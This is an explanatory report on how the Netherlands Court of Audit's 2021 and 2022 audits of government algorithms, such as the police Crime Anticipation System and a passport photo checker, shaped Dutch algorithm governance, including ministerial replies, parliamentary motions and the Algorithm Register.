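# How the Netherlands Court of Audit's 2021 and 2022 algorithm audits under Arno Visser influenced Dutch AI governance

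## The 2021 audit and the government's first reply

The Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) is the independent state body that audits Dutch central government. In January 2021 and May 2022, under its president Arno Visser, it published two audits of the algorithms that ministries and their agencies use. By January 2023 the country had a public Algorithm Register, and the Dutch Data Protection Authority had begun to coordinate the supervision of algorithms. These changes cannot be attributed to the audits alone, because members of parliament, a benefits scandal and European legislation added pressure for them in the same years, and ministers often credited those influences rather than the Court.

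The Court examines whether the state raises and spends public money lawfully, and whether policy achieves its aims at a reasonable cost. It chooses its own subjects, although parliament and the cabinet may ask it to look into something, according to its annual report (Algemene Rekenkamer, *Geïntegreerd Verslag 2021*, 2022). By law, its auditors have access to the records and documents of every part of central government. But the Court cannot fine a ministry or order it to switch off an algorithm, so pressure to follow its advice has to come from elsewhere, chiefly from the House of Representatives (Tweede Kamer), the directly elected chamber of parliament.

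Visser joined the Court's three-member board on 15 January 2013 and became president on 15 October 2015 (Netherlands Court of Audit, 2022). He resigned to lead Bouwend Nederland, the builders' trade association, and left at the end of 2022, so both audits fall within his presidency. Board member Ewout Irrgang then became acting president, the Court (Algemene Rekenkamer) reported. Pieter Duisenberg was president by September 2026, when he explained the Court's view of the budget in NPO Radio 1's *Wat is de kritiek van de Algemene Rekenkamer op de begroting?* (2026).

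The Court defines an algorithm broadly, as any set of rules that a computer applies by itself to calculate an answer or solve a problem. This covers both neural networks and decision trees with a handful of branches, and most of what the auditors found was closer to the latter.

The childcare benefits scandal dominated Dutch politics when the Court sent its algorithm report to the House on 26 January 2021. For years the Dutch tax authority had wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded back their childcare benefit, often tens of thousands of euros, over small errors or missing paperwork. The tax authority used a risk model to select applications for checking, and in July 2020 the Data Protection Authority found that it had processed applicants' nationality unlawfully and in a discriminatory way. A parliamentary committee reported on the affair in December 2020, and the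 cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021, one day after the Court's board adopted the algorithm report.

### What the ministries handed in

The Netherlands Court of Audit announced the audit in February 2020, before the parliamentary inquiry published its report. That same month, judges ruled that the law behind SyRI, a system that linked public bodies' files to detect fraud, infringed citizens' privacy too far. *Understanding algorithms* (2021), the English edition of *Aandacht voor algoritmes*, cited that ruling, along with members of parliament's worries about discrimination and the debate over a Covid-19 notification app. The auditors wanted to "demystify" algorithms by finding out what they did and did not do.

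The auditors began by sending the ministries a questionnaire about predictive and prescriptive algorithms that had a substantial effect on what government does, or on decisions about a particular case, citizen or business. A predictive algorithm estimates what will happen, such as how many people will phone a call centre. A prescriptive algorithm works out what needs to be done, for example by determining whether an applicant is entitled to a grant.

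The Education Ministry's completed copy of the Algemene Rekenkamer's questionnaire, *Vragenlijst Zicht op Algoritmes*, illustrates how loose the count was. The Court asked for up to ten of the most important algorithms in use, and the ministry described four. It left out algorithms at its own headquarters, the National Archive and the national library, saying they did not affect decisions. One of the four entries was a rules engine that the ministry's executive agency, DUO, uses to run a range of schemes for citizens and schools. Another official might have entered each scheme separately and reported a much higher number.

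The ministries together reported 86 algorithms, which the Court split in a chart into 29 that take decisions automatically and 57 that do not. The figure covers only the predictive and prescriptive algorithms that the ministries themselves reported as important in 2020. In the Dutch original, the Algemene Rekenkamer's *Aandacht voor algoritmes* (2021), the auditors called the exercise self-reporting and wrote that they had expressly not aimed for completeness. They added in the afterword that they had not checked whether the ministries' lists were complete. Members of parliament later relied on the figure.

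Nearly every ministry, and the chief information officer (CIO) of central government, told the auditors that they had no good central overview of the algorithms in use. Several described the audit as their first step towards one. The Court concluded that ministers could not act in time against risks they did not know about.

About 60 per cent of the reported algorithms were predictive, and no more than 10 per cent were technically complex. Half automated routine administration or simple legislation. A quarter supported specialists, like the sonar software the public works agency uses to locate objects on the seabed. The remaining quarter selected cases for closer inspection. The Foreign Ministry, for instance, sorted visa applications into likely successes and complex or risky ones before an official looked at them. The Court considered this last use the most delicate. A risk profile can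 conflict with the law or discriminate through hidden flaws in the data, and the official who receives the computer's advice may rely on it too much.

The auditors' main conclusions were fairly mild. They found no fully self-learning algorithms and saw much attention to privacy. They could examine what they were shown, so they did not consider algorithms a "black box". They also concluded that the only algorithms taking decisions automatically were simple administrative ones that had no effect on citizens.

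That last claim is hard to reconcile with the auditors' own material. One of their examples was the grant scheme for owners of listed houses, where a decision tree determines entitlement without human intervention. The Education Ministry had also listed both that scheme and DUO's rules engine as automated decision-making, and described the effect as people getting what they were entitled to. A grant affects the citizen who receives it, even if the rule is simple and errors are rare. Elsewhere in the report, the auditors wrote of "limited" effects or no "substantial" impact, which is more defensible.

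### The framework and its first test

The Court found plenty of guidelines on algorithms but no practical tool that brought them together, so it made one. This audit framework (toetsingskader) lists about sixty risks, each paired with a question for the auditor, and has five parts. The first, governance and accountability, covers purpose, roles, expertise and monitoring over the algorithm's whole life. The second, model and data, covers design choices, data quality, bias and testing. The third, privacy, follows the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. The fourth, IT general controls, covers the ordinary safeguards of any computer system, such as access rights, control over code changes and back-ups. For the fifth, ethics, the Court linked many of the questions in the other four parts to numbered ethical principles, such as human oversight and fairness, rather than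 writing separate questions.

To see how the framework tests for bias, suppose an agency uses a decision tree to select applications for an extra check. The auditor starts with seven general questions, including whether the algorithm uses personal data, whether it learns, and whether it advises an official or acts automatically. The answers determine which detailed questions apply. Under "model and data", the auditor asks whether the agency has guarded against bias in its modelling choices and whether the data contain any. The data matter because the tree is built on old files. If inspectors used to check one group more often, they will have recorded more errors in that group, and the tree will select more of its members for checks. The auditor also asks whether the data are representative of the people to whom the agency applies the tree, and whether anyone monitors the output.

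Under privacy, the auditor also checks whether the data or the model lead to discrimination, contrary to the Dutch constitution or the European Convention on Human Rights. Under governance, the auditor checks whether the agency regularly assesses the risks and documents the result. The scores on all the answers indicate how well the agency controls the risk. The framework has no numerical threshold for when a difference between groups counts as "undesirable", so the auditor has to judge this.

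The Court tried the framework on three algorithms, which it did not name: a decision tree that recommends checks on citizens' applications, a system that detects non-standard objects for inspectors, and facial recognition at the entrance to a site or building. All three more or less fully met the privacy requirements. IT controls were the weakest area. For two of the three, officials could not show that basic safeguards were in place, because an outside party ran the system and they had assumed it was doing so properly. Programmers and privacy experts had usually helped develop the algorithms, but lawyers and policy advisers had often not been involved.

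Two findings from this test show how good aims can conflict. One algorithm was designed to flag a problem with an application without giving the reason, so that the official would investigate and not just follow the computer. In another case, the agency did not store the data because it wanted to comply with privacy law, so the auditors could not establish afterwards whether the algorithm had been fair.

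### Six recommendations and a cautious reply

The Court made six recommendations to the cabinet. Raymond Knops, the state secretary for the interior, who coordinated IT across central government, replied on behalf of all ministries on 22 December 2020. His letter to Visser, the Ministerie van BZK's *Conceptrapport 'Aandacht voor algoritmes'* (2020), was friendly. He recognised the conclusions and thanked the Court for contributing to better services, but he was much more guarded about the individual recommendations.

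| The Court's recommendation | Knops's reply | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Publish uniform definitions and quality requirements | Work is under way, but uniformity has to leave room for each ministry's own needs | Accepted, with a qualification |
| Give citizens insight into algorithms and a place to take questions | Guidelines are under revision and a human rights assessment is in development; existing law already gives insight | Deferred |
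| Document agreements on use and monitor compliance | Existing policy papers are the concrete result | Treated as already done |
| Turn the audit framework into practical quality requirements | The cabinet is working on this with the Court and the internal auditor, but must first study burden and feasibility | Accepted, with a qualification |
| Involve all relevant disciplines in development | This is already the norm; the mix depends on staff, money and time | Accepted in principle, treated as existing practice |
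| Keep sight of how IT general controls work | Extra reports can help, but control must stay in balance with paperwork | Accepted, with a qualification |

Knops gave no dates in any of these answers. The Court had wanted each ministry's CIO to be responsible for turning the framework into design standards, but Knops did not address that suggestion. As proof of agreements on use and monitoring, he cited policy papers from October 2019, which predated the audit and could hardly count as a response to it.

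Knops's answer on informing citizens had the least substance. The auditors had written that formal compliance with the GDPR was not enough, because people could not easily find out which algorithms affected them or where to object. They proposed putting this information in a single logical place and suggested, as one option, a dashboard like the existing one for large government IT projects. This is the closest the 2021 report comes to the later Algorithm Register. Knops did not respond to the dashboard suggestion. He spent most of his answer correcting the impression that SyRI had been in general use, when the government had applied it only in a limited number of projects.

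He also objected to the method, writing that the Court did not do justice to good examples elsewhere in government because it generalised from three algorithms. His concern about the sample size was fair, but three cases also cannot show that practice elsewhere was better. He asked for more insight into how much room ministries have to experiment.

In its afterword, the Netherlands Court of Audit maintained most of its positions in response to Knops. It noted that officials in virtually all ministries had themselves asked for more uniformity, and said that agreements on the use of algorithms had to be "consistent, verifiable and binding". Knops had called interdisciplinary cooperation standard procedure, but the Court's auditors had found too little of it. The Court was sympathetic to experiments but did not want them to compromise citizens' rights. It promised to keep following the subject.

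The press was more critical than Knops. In an interview for the Court's annual report, Lourens Visser, the central government's CIO (not the Court's president, Arno Visser), complained that newspapers had distorted a nuanced audit report, which he attributed to the aftermath of the benefits scandal. He may be right, but the same annual report summarised the audit's message as a lack of overview among ministers and a lack of proper quality control, so unfavourable headlines had some basis. Lourens Visser also named the audit as one of several reports behind the plan for an algorithm supervisor.

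### The progress letter of June 2021

Knops's reply had promised a project group and an agenda for action. Both came in a letter to the House on 10 June 2021, Kabinet (2021), which he signed with three colleagues from what was by then a caretaker cabinet. They set out eight actions instead of going through the Court's recommendations, and said that most of these actions had other origins.

The project group originated in a policy paper by Jan Middendorp, a member of the House, and the cabinet had announced it in October 2020, before the Court published its audit. An adopted motion by another member, Farid Azarkan, led to the committee to review the guidelines on data analysis, and a motion by Jesse Klaver and others led to the study of a possible algorithm register. A motion is a request that the House puts to a vote; it carries political weight but does not bind the government. The ministers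 linked several of these motions to the parliamentary inquiry into childcare benefits. On legislation, the Netherlands would follow the European Commission's April 2021 proposal for what became the EU AI Act if it offered enough safeguards.

The Court's audit framework is its clearest influence on the letter. The ministers listed it among fifteen instruments, from UNESCO's draft recommendation on AI ethics to a code for children's rights online, and labelled it "not binding". Only one of the fifteen, the GDPR's data protection impact assessment, was already compulsory. The Central Government Audit Service (Auditdienst Rijk, ADR), the government's internal auditor, was testing a separate framework. In their eighth action, the ministers therefore offered to help the Court and the ADR develop one consistent framework for public bodies. The offer followed up on the most definite of Knops's promises,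 but ministries would still be free to ignore the resulting framework.

The Court had less influence on transparency. In an annex, the civil servants of the Projectgroep normering en toezicht algoritmen listed *Aandacht voor algoritmes* as one of several publications that recommended transparency, along with the Commission's requirements for trustworthy AI and the government's own guidelines. They also repeated its finding that the few AI algorithms in government were still explainable. They saw no legal gaps in supervision and, for the time being, no need for a new supervisor. The Data Protection Authority took on its coordinating role a year and a half later.

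### Visser's own part

Both audits were the work of the Court rather than of Visser personally. He and the Court's secretary, Cornelis van der Werf, signed the letter that sent the first report to the House (Algemene Rekenkamer, 2021), in which they described the report as "adopted by us", meaning the Court. They signed an almost identical letter (Algemene Rekenkamer, 2022) for the second audit, in which the auditors applied the framework to nine algorithms. Vice-president Irrgang gave the speech explaining the Court's approach at the conference Better Algorithms for Better Policies on 30 November 2021, and the slides are available as the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Presentation Understanding & auditing algorithms* (2021).

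Visser's public statements add little about algorithms specifically. That same November he was the speaker at the second Digital Citizenship Lecture, an event about citizens' dealings with digital government that Roefs (2021) opened. In his foreword to the annual report for 2021, he presented the algorithm audit as an example of the Court's new strategy of starting from citizens and businesses, and he announced a multi-year research programme on digitalisation. According to the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Farewell to Arno Visser* (2022), his farewell speech to the staff compared audit reports in general to a painting or a novel, which is not reality but makes people think and is allowed to be troublesome.

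Irrgang credited Visser with a difficult reorganisation that had left the Court more flexible and more "data-driven". That may well have made algorithm audits easier to carry out, but Irrgang did not say whose idea they were.

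## The 2022 audit of nine algorithms and what ministers did about it

The auditors tried out their framework on three unnamed algorithms in 2021. In the second audit, they applied it to nine and named the organisation behind each. The Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) published the results as *Algoritmes getoetst* on 18 May 2022, together with its annual audit of the ministries.

The auditors chose the nine algorithms from the list that ministries had supplied for the first audit and from cases found through the press, the National Ombudsman, the research institute TNO and the Court's own audit teams. They looked for algorithms that strongly affected citizens or businesses and that they thought agencies were most likely to be using badly, across a range of policy fields and techniques. Six of the nine failed, but the auditors warned against drawing conclusions about central government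 as a whole because they had selected for risk.

Each algorithm also had to be in use, which ruled out two early candidates, the tax authority's risk model from the benefits scandal and a Social Insurance Bank pilot for detecting misuse of personal care budgets. The health minister had halted the pilot because a national version needed a change in the law. The auditors pointed out that in both cases, stopping meant staff had to do more checks by hand. Several agencies used the same argument to keep algorithms that had failed the audit.

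### Three passes and six failures

The auditors used documents and interviews to rate each safeguard as effective, partly effective or not effective, and then judged how much risk remained. An ineffective safeguard meant a high remaining risk unless the context or another measure reduced it. At least two auditors scored each algorithm, and the agency could send in more documents before the score became final. One serious gap was enough for an algorithm to fail the audit. The published chart groups the scores under twelve headings, such as monitoring, bias in the data and access control. It uses the same colour for medium and high risk, so readers cannot tell which of the two an agency had under a given heading.

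| Organisation | What it used the algorithm for | Result and main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Central Office for Motor Vehicle Driver Testing (CBR) | Assessing whether people are medically fit to drive | Passed |
| Central Judicial Collection Agency (CJIB) | Matching traffic fines to names and addresses | Passed |
| Benefits Intelligence Agency (IB) | Sending municipalities signals for checks on welfare payments | Passed |
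| Netherlands Enterprise Agency (RVO) | Assessing claims for Covid-19 business support | Failed: mainly IT controls |
| Benefits department (Toeslagen) | Assessing housing benefit applications | Failed: mainly IT controls |
| Social Insurance Bank (SVB) | Assessing state pension applications | Failed: mainly IT controls |
| National Office for Identity Data (RvIG) | Checking the quality of passport photos | Failed: outsourcing, bias, no privacy assessment, IT controls |
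| Directorate-General for Migration | Searching for earlier registrations of foreign nationals | Failed: outsourcing, IT controls |
| Police | Forecasting where and when crime is likely | Failed: bias, no privacy assessment, surplus data, IT controls |

The collection agency's system shows what an algorithm needed to pass the audit. The agency sends a number plate to the vehicle registration authority, receives the owner's name and address, and posts the fine. It had a written agreement with the authority on the quality of this service and regularly monitored availability, performance and faults.

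The auditors classed only the passport photo checker and the police system as technically complex, and both failed. Of the seven simple algorithms, three passed and four failed. IT controls were the most common weakness, as in the first audit. Six organisations did not know whether only the right staff could access or change the data and the algorithm. The Court had reported similar problems in central government for years, so the weakness was not limited to algorithms.

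Four of the nine algorithms made some decisions automatically, and the auditors said these decisions directly affected citizens or businesses. In 2021, by contrast, they had concluded that automatic decisions had no effect on citizens. In all four cases, the computer could approve straightforward applications and an official looked at the rest, so nobody was refused without human involvement.

The National Office for Identity Data had outsourced its passport photo checker under a contract without clear agreements about the algorithm, and did not know which features of a photo the software used. If the software rejected the photos of one nationality more often than others, the office would have had no way to notice. The case also qualifies a finding from 2021, when the auditors did not consider government algorithms a "black box".

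### The police system in detail

The police used the Crime Anticipation System (CAS) to forecast burglary, street robbery, vandalism, drug dealing and other common offences, and all local teams had access to its results. According to the Algorithm Register's *Crime Anticipation System (CAS)* entry, the system divided a team's area into squares of 125 by 125 metres. It counted how many incidents of one type of crime occurred in and around each square over twelve weeks, and how many known suspects of that crime lived nearby. A statistical model called logistic regression then weighed these indicators to estimate the probability of a new incident. The team saw the riskiest squares and times on a map, and its information staff combined this with other police information to advise where officers should go.

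The auditors recommended comparing an algorithm's results for different groups of people to meet the framework's requirement on bias. The police made no such check, although CAS relied on historical data. If officers had watched some neighbourhoods more closely in the past, the forecasts could send them back there more often than the level of crime justified. The auditors could not rule this out, but they did not establish that it had happened.

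The auditors also found that the police had not carried out a data protection impact assessment, the GDPR's procedure for identifying privacy risks in advance, and had collected data on nationality that they did not need and did not use in the calculations.

The auditors accepted that the model contained no variables that encourage discrimination, such as nationality or something derived from it. *Vragen van het lid El Abassi (DENK)* (El Abassi and Van Weel, 2026) is a written exchange between a member of the House and the justice minister about the data behind CAS. In it, Van Weel, the minister, wrote that until the end of 2022 the data had included neighbourhood statistics on income, age, household composition and socio-economic status. Such figures can be correlated with migration background even if nobody enters a nationality, so the auditors' finding needs some caution.

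The police rejected most of the criticism in a statement attached to the Ministerie van BZK's *Reactie op rapport 'algoritmes getoetst'* (2022). They argued that CAS made forecasts about areas and took no decisions about individuals, and that the auditors had therefore wrongly implied it was high-risk. They also objected that the auditors had applied the GDPR, although the Police Data Act governs police files. Dilan Yeşilgöz-Zegerius, then justice minister, made the same objection in answers that the Tweede Kamer (2022) published that November, but conceded that nobody could predict whether applying the right law would have changed the result.

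The police considered an impact assessment unnecessary under their own law because the risk was low, and the legal objection has some merit on that point. It has little relevance to the missing bias check, because forecasts can be biased whichever law applies.

Yeşilgöz-Zegerius had a better argument on bias. In answers published by the Tweede Kamer (2022) in June, she wrote that the crime data came mainly from citizens' reports, which limits the effect of the police's own habits. But CAS also forecast drug dealing, which often has no victim to report it, and the number of known suspects in an area depends partly on police work. Comparing results would have been more convincing than either side's reasoning.

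After talking to the auditors, the police decided on one change, which was to block certain data on arrival instead of filtering them out later. They complained that the Court had left this out of its report.

### How ministers and agencies responded

Alexandra van Huffelen, the state secretary for digitalisation, now had the coordinating role Knops held in 2021. Her reply reached the Court on 11 May 2022, a week before publication. She called the verdict firm and promised to work with the ministries on the shortcomings. Unlike Knops, she had also made a specific request, that the responsible information and privacy officers examine whether the six failing algorithms could stay in use during repairs. She concluded from their assessments that all six could.

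These officers worked for the agencies and ministries concerned, so they did not provide an independent second opinion. The statements that the Ministerie van BZK attached also varied widely in content.

The National Office for Identity Data accepted the findings on its safeguards and did the most in response. It carried out the missing impact assessment, set requirements for its supplier and barred the supplier from changing the algorithm without the Office's knowledge. It argued that the software checked only the position and cropping of a photo, and that an official could always overrule it. But it did not report comparing rejection rates between groups, which would have directly addressed the Court's concern about discrimination.

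The Netherlands Enterprise Agency had resolved its privacy finding and taken extra measures on the three remaining findings. It thought that stopping the use of the algorithm would be disproportionate, because businesses hit by the pandemic would have received money late or not at all.

The Benefits department kept its arrangements and signed a document accepting the risk. It argued that general controls over its whole computer environment also protected the algorithm. The auditors had considered and rejected this argument. They thought agencies referred too often to general controls, while an algorithm needed specific protection against changes to the code and manipulation of the data.

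The Social Insurance Bank wrote that its algorithm could stay in use while it took measures to meet the framework. It also objected that the framework was aimed mainly at self-learning algorithms, while its own algorithm was a simple set of rules. This objection is weak because the driver-testing office's decision tree had passed the same test.

The Directorate-General for Migration considered the risks acceptable. It argued that without the search function, officials would more often register the same person twice. Its IT supplier was to comply fully with the government's security baseline (BIO) by the end of 2022.

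In its afterword, the Netherlands Court of Audit praised Van Huffelen for taking her coordinating task seriously, but noted that several agencies did not accept the findings as she had. It defended the framework as a collection of existing laws and norms. It called the replies from the police and the migration directorate worrying, and suggested that the responsible minister ask both to address the risks. It repeated this criticism in its press release.

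### The answers of October 2022

The House's committee on digital affairs sent Van Huffelen 32 questions about the audit. Officials from different ministries spent months discussing the answers, along with three other letters on algorithms, according to CIO Rijk's memo to the state secretary, *Schriftelijke vragen Tweede Kamer n.a.v. rekenkamer Algoritmes getoetst* (2022). Van Huffelen sent the answers on 7 October, and they appear in the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2022).

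One question was about the dismissive tone of the police. The justice minister did not recognise that description and replied that the police were listing further measures on every point the Court had raised. She added that the auditors had rated 23 of the police's safeguards as effective, and that most of the others existed but were poorly documented. This fairly corrected members who had read the chart as showing that the police met none of the requirements, although auditors cannot verify safeguards that nobody has recorded.

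The state secretary for justice agreed with the Court's general conclusions but questioned its verdict on the migration directorate. He did not see why a simple search function should count as high-risk, or how it could be biased. The algorithm returns only a percentage showing how closely two sets of personal details match, and an official decides whether they belong to the same person. He accepted that he was still responsible despite the outsourcing, and promised an impact analysis based on the GDPR and the Court's framework.

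The strongest case for using an algorithm came from the business support scheme. The Enterprise Agency had received 722,000 applications and decided 49 per cent within a week and 96 per cent within eight weeks. The ministry estimated that the agency would have needed more than 400 extra specialists in the busiest periods without the risk model. These figures show that the model saved time, but not that it sorted the applications correctly. The auditors had found that the agency had no documented analysis of the differences between what businesses claimed and what they received.

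Van Huffelen was less accommodating about the Court's recommendations than she had been in May. The auditors wanted IT controls designed specifically for algorithms, but she chose a "generic approach" because algorithms could not be separated from other IT systems. She wrote that the Court had identified remaining risks, not problems, and that she knew of no incidents caused by poor IT controls. She could not say how many government algorithms made decisions automatically or whether any were self-learning. Asked how each ministry tested its algorithms against the Court's framework, she referred to other rules and to guidance that her ministry was still writing.

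In May she had also promised the House and the Court a fuller response, with details for each agency, before the summer recess. She did not mention that response in October, and it is unclear whether she sent it.

### What became of the six failing algorithms

The police phased out CAS from 1 December 2025, more than three years after the audit, following an internal evaluation. In June 2024 the Algorithm Register still listed the system as in use, with a completed human rights assessment. That assessment also dealt with risks to citizens, but it was different from the privacy assessment that the auditors had found missing.

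They did so with little publicity, and the newspaper *NRC* reported it only in February 2026. In his answers to El Abassi the following month, Van Weel said that the criteria for CAS no longer met current standards and that repairs would take more effort than they were worth. He also acknowledged that its exact operational value had been unclear. The police had begun to tighten their internal checks on algorithms about a year and a half earlier.

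Van Weel wrote that the police had changed the algorithm several times, partly because of concerns voiced by organisations such as Amnesty International. The Court's auditors had raised one of the same concerns, that the system could reproduce existing bias, and their framework also includes clear aims and measurable quality among its criteria. Their work may have contributed to the decision, but Van Weel did not mention the Court.

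The outcomes for the other five are less clear. The National Office for Identity Data and the Enterprise Agency reported repairs in 2022, and by that October the support scheme was in its financial settlement stage. The Benefits department had accepted its risks. The Social Insurance Bank and the migration directorate had promised improvements, but there is no public sign of whether they completed them, or of the results of the impact analysis on the migration algorithm.

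The Court had promised to track progress on all its recommendations. It continued to audit three algorithms a year, according to the Ministerie van BZK's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025) of 11 February. But it seems to have moved on to new algorithms instead of retesting old ones. In its audit of the Justice Ministry for 2025, for example, the Court examined a different police algorithm, called iTrechter.

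### Motion 985

The audit's finding on access control came up again in the House on 28 March 2023, when Hind Dekker-Abdulaziz, a member for the liberal party D66, proposed motion 985 (text in the Tweede Kamer's *Inzet algoritmes en data-ethiek binnen de rijksoverheid*). She noted that access control had been inadequate for six of the nine algorithms the Court examined. She asked the government to introduce a compulsory assessment before public bodies collect or process personal data, so that only people who need the data can see them.

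Her figure is correct. The auditors had written that six organisations lacked insight into who had access. That is slightly different from finding that unauthorised people had looked at the data, which the motion did not claim.

Van Huffelen replied that the motion supported existing policy, because the BIO and the GDPR already required strict access control. She offered to take it over, which means the government adopts a motion without a vote. Dekker-Abdulaziz nodded, and the chair recorded the motion as taken over.

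The House therefore never voted on the motion, and Van Huffelen made no new commitment. Her description of the rules was accurate, but the same rules had applied when six of the nine organisations fell short. The motion called for a compulsory check in advance, and she did not explain how existing policy provided one. There is no sign that the government later introduced one.

In another motion that evening, Stephan van Baarle and Barbara Kathmann asked for model contracts with safeguards against discrimination when public bodies outsource algorithms. The motion concerned a problem the auditors had found at the identity office and the migration directorate, although the two did not cite the Court for this. Van Huffelen advised against the motion because she planned to cover the matter in her ministry's forthcoming guidance.

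### From the Court's framework to the Algorithm Framework

That guidance was the Implementation Framework for Algorithms, later renamed the Algorithm Framework (Algoritmekader). The clearest evidence that it drew on the Court's work is in Van Huffelen's October answers, where she called the Court's audit framework "an important building block". She also named the framework of the Central Government Audit Service (ADR), the human rights assessment, a handbook on preventing discrimination and forthcoming European rules. When a member asked whether the audit was a reason to draw up a general framework, she described the audit as one of a series of recent reports by several institutions.

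Her answers describe a plan, so they do not show how many of the Court's questions reached the finished text. Similar wording would not show this either, because the frameworks share sources. The Algemene Rekenkamer's *Bronnen*, the source list for the Court's framework, includes the ADR's 2018 framework for IT controls, the European ethics guidelines and a model review framework from the British audit office. The Court had therefore borrowed from the ADR before the ministry drew on both. It is unclear whether the ADR used the Court's questions in its own algorithm framework, but Van Huffelen traced the ADR's 2022 study of algorithms in government to an initiative taken when the Court began its audit.

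The Court's framework also had some direct use. Van Huffelen described it as an important aid for the tax authority and the Benefits department when they assess the risks of their algorithms, but she did not require ministries to apply it.

By 2025 the ministry wanted a framework that auditors could test against. Eddie van Marum, by then the responsible state secretary, set out the plan on 9 September in the Ministerie van BZK's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025). An independent IT auditor would judge whether an organisation met the requirements, and the organisation's board would answer for the result, first to elected representatives and then to supervisors. The ADR would investigate whether the existing Algorithm Framework was practical and auditable. The Centre for Information Security and Privacy Protection, a government expertise centre,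 would develop detailed norms with the IT auditing profession.

Van Marum attributed the plan to the national digitalisation strategy and to a wish within government and the House for a framework that also covered compliance. He did not mention the Court, although it had asked the cabinet in 2021 to turn its own framework into practical quality requirements. The new plan also had to take account of the EU AI Act, so the ministry could not simply have adopted the older framework. But more than four years after Knops accepted that recommendation, the government was still working on norms that auditors could use.

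## The Algorithm Register from 2021 to 2026

The Algorithm Register is a website where ministries, municipalities and other public bodies describe the algorithms they use. It is meant for the public, while the Algorithm Framework is guidance for officials who build and use algorithms. The idea for the register reached the cabinet through the House rather than the Court's first audit.

### The motions behind the register

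In September 2025 the Interior Ministry (Ministerie van BZK) credited the register partly to a motion by Jesse Klaver, who led GroenLinks (GreenLeft) when he proposed it. The motion is among the papers of the parliamentary inquiry into childcare benefits and appears to date from the House's debate on that inquiry on 19 January 2021, a week before the Court sent the House its first algorithm audit. In a February 2023 debate, Klaver's party colleague Kauthar Bouchallikh said the House had adopted his motion two years earlier, which fits that date (Tweede Kamer, *Verslag van een commissiedebat*, 2023). She said the motion also asked the government to stop using nationality, ethnicity and place of birth in risk models.

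If that date is right, the published audit cannot have prompted the motion. The Court also did not recommend a register as such, although its auditors suggested a dashboard that would have served much the same purpose. Klaver and the Court therefore wanted similar things at almost the same time, and the ministers followed up on Klaver's motion.

By the autumn of 2021 the government had announced an algorithm register. *Motie van het lid Dassen c.s.* (Dassen, Leijten and colleagues, 2021), a motion of 28 October, asked the government to require public bodies to use it. Seven members of parliament signed the motion, led by Laurens Dassen of the pro-European party Volt. They argued that algorithmic decisions can discriminate and that transparency helps people check decisions about themselves, but they did not mention the Court of Audit.

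State secretary Van Huffelen put the first version of the register online on 21 December 2022. In her letter to the House that day, *Stand van zaken Algoritmeregister* (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2022), she cited both motions and the coalition agreement of January 2022, in which the governing parties wanted the law to provide for checks on algorithms for discrimination and arbitrariness. She wrote that such checks required transparency and that the government was often not transparent enough.

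The Court's audit framework was a documented source for the design of the register's entries. Public bodies fill in a fixed list of fields, called a metadata standard, so that they all describe their algorithms in the same way. An innovation project on public control of algorithms had developed the list. Van Huffelen named the Court's framework first among its sources, followed by several impact assessment methods and existing registers such as Amsterdam's. She did not specify which fields came from the Court, and some, such as an algorithm's purpose, would probably have been included anyway.

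### What an entry contains

Each public body is responsible for its own entries. Staff typed in the data for the first version by hand after consulting the bodies concerned. The fields include the algorithm's purpose, its impact and whether the body analysed the risks before using it. Van Huffelen later told the House that entries should also show how the algorithm works and whether the body had carried out a human rights assessment and a data protection impact assessment.

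The police's entry on their crime forecasting system is informative, covering the size of the squares on the map, the indicators and the statistical method. But when Evert Jan Slootweg of the Christian Democrats looked through the register in February 2023, he found that entries often lacked a clear description of how the algorithm was applied. In the debate where he raised this, Van Huffelen acknowledged that the website did not yet fully meet the government's accessibility standard. Her staff were touring libraries to ask people how to improve it.

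Some critics wanted more than better descriptions. Bouchallikh passed on a warning from the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights that registration is not enough, because someone also has to keep checking the systems. Kathmann, of the Labour Party, proposed motion 995, asking the government to study whether expert teams with confidential access to an algorithm could help combat discrimination. Van Huffelen thought this was a very good idea and left the motion to the House's judgement.

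The 2022 audit supports their point. A register entry is a public body's own account of its algorithm, whereas the Court's auditors asked for evidence. The National Office for Identity Data did not fully understand its own passport photo checker, so it could not have fully described the checker in a register.

Some algorithms can stay out of the register or appear without full details. Van Huffelen's launch letter allowed exceptions for criminal investigation, law enforcement, defence and intelligence gathering. On 28 March 2023, Renske Leijten of the Socialist Party proposed motion 987 to end the exception for law enforcement, arguing that law enforcement algorithms can have drastic consequences and must not lead to discrimination. Van Huffelen advised against the motion because people could abuse the information, but said the authorities could still publish part of it. When Van Baarle asked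 who would decide which details to withhold, and on what grounds, Van Huffelen promised to say more in the forthcoming guidance.

The police and other justice bodies register some of their systems. In 2025 the two ministries responsible for justice and asylum reported 32 entries, including six from the police and four from the national forensic institute (Tweede Kamer, 2025). That November the Directoraat-Generaal Digitalisering en Overheidsorganisatie (2025), the Interior Ministry's digital policy department, wrote that public bodies must be able to justify using an exception. This rule is useful, but citizens cannot ask for the justification if they don't know the algorithm exists.

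### Twenty-eight against 86

Two months after the launch, members of the House used the Court's count to measure the register's progress. The committee on digital affairs debated algorithms on 15 February 2023, with both audits on the agenda. Bouchallikh pointed out that central government had registered fewer than 30 algorithms, while the Court had counted at least 86. She asked for a deadline and wanted the algorithms with the greatest impact registered first. Some high-risk ones, such as those for detecting fraud, were still missing. Dekker-Abdulaziz was disappointed that so few public bodies were cooperating voluntarily, and cited the 2022 audit as evidence that the government still used several high-risk algorithms.

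They relied on the Court's figure because Van Huffelen had no total of her own. Van Baarle repeatedly asked her how many high-risk algorithms the government used and how she defined them. She referred to the draft EU AI Act and said the term covered systems that help decide who receives a benefit, but not those that control lifts or traffic lights. She admitted she did not yet know the number for certain.

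On 28 March, Van Baarle and Kathmann repeated Bouchallikh's comparison in motion 992, with the figures now at 28 and 86. They asked the government to require public bodies to register all high-risk algorithms before the end of the year, whatever the outcome of the European negotiations.

Hawre Rahimi of the liberal VVD saw 109 algorithms in the register and asked whether there was a second register. Van Baarle replied that he had used the Court's inventory (Tweede Kamer), but this did not explain the difference. The figure of 109 was most likely the total for all public bodies, including municipalities, and 28 the number from central government, which is how Bouchallikh had presented her figure. If so, Rahimi's objection did not affect the motion's argument.

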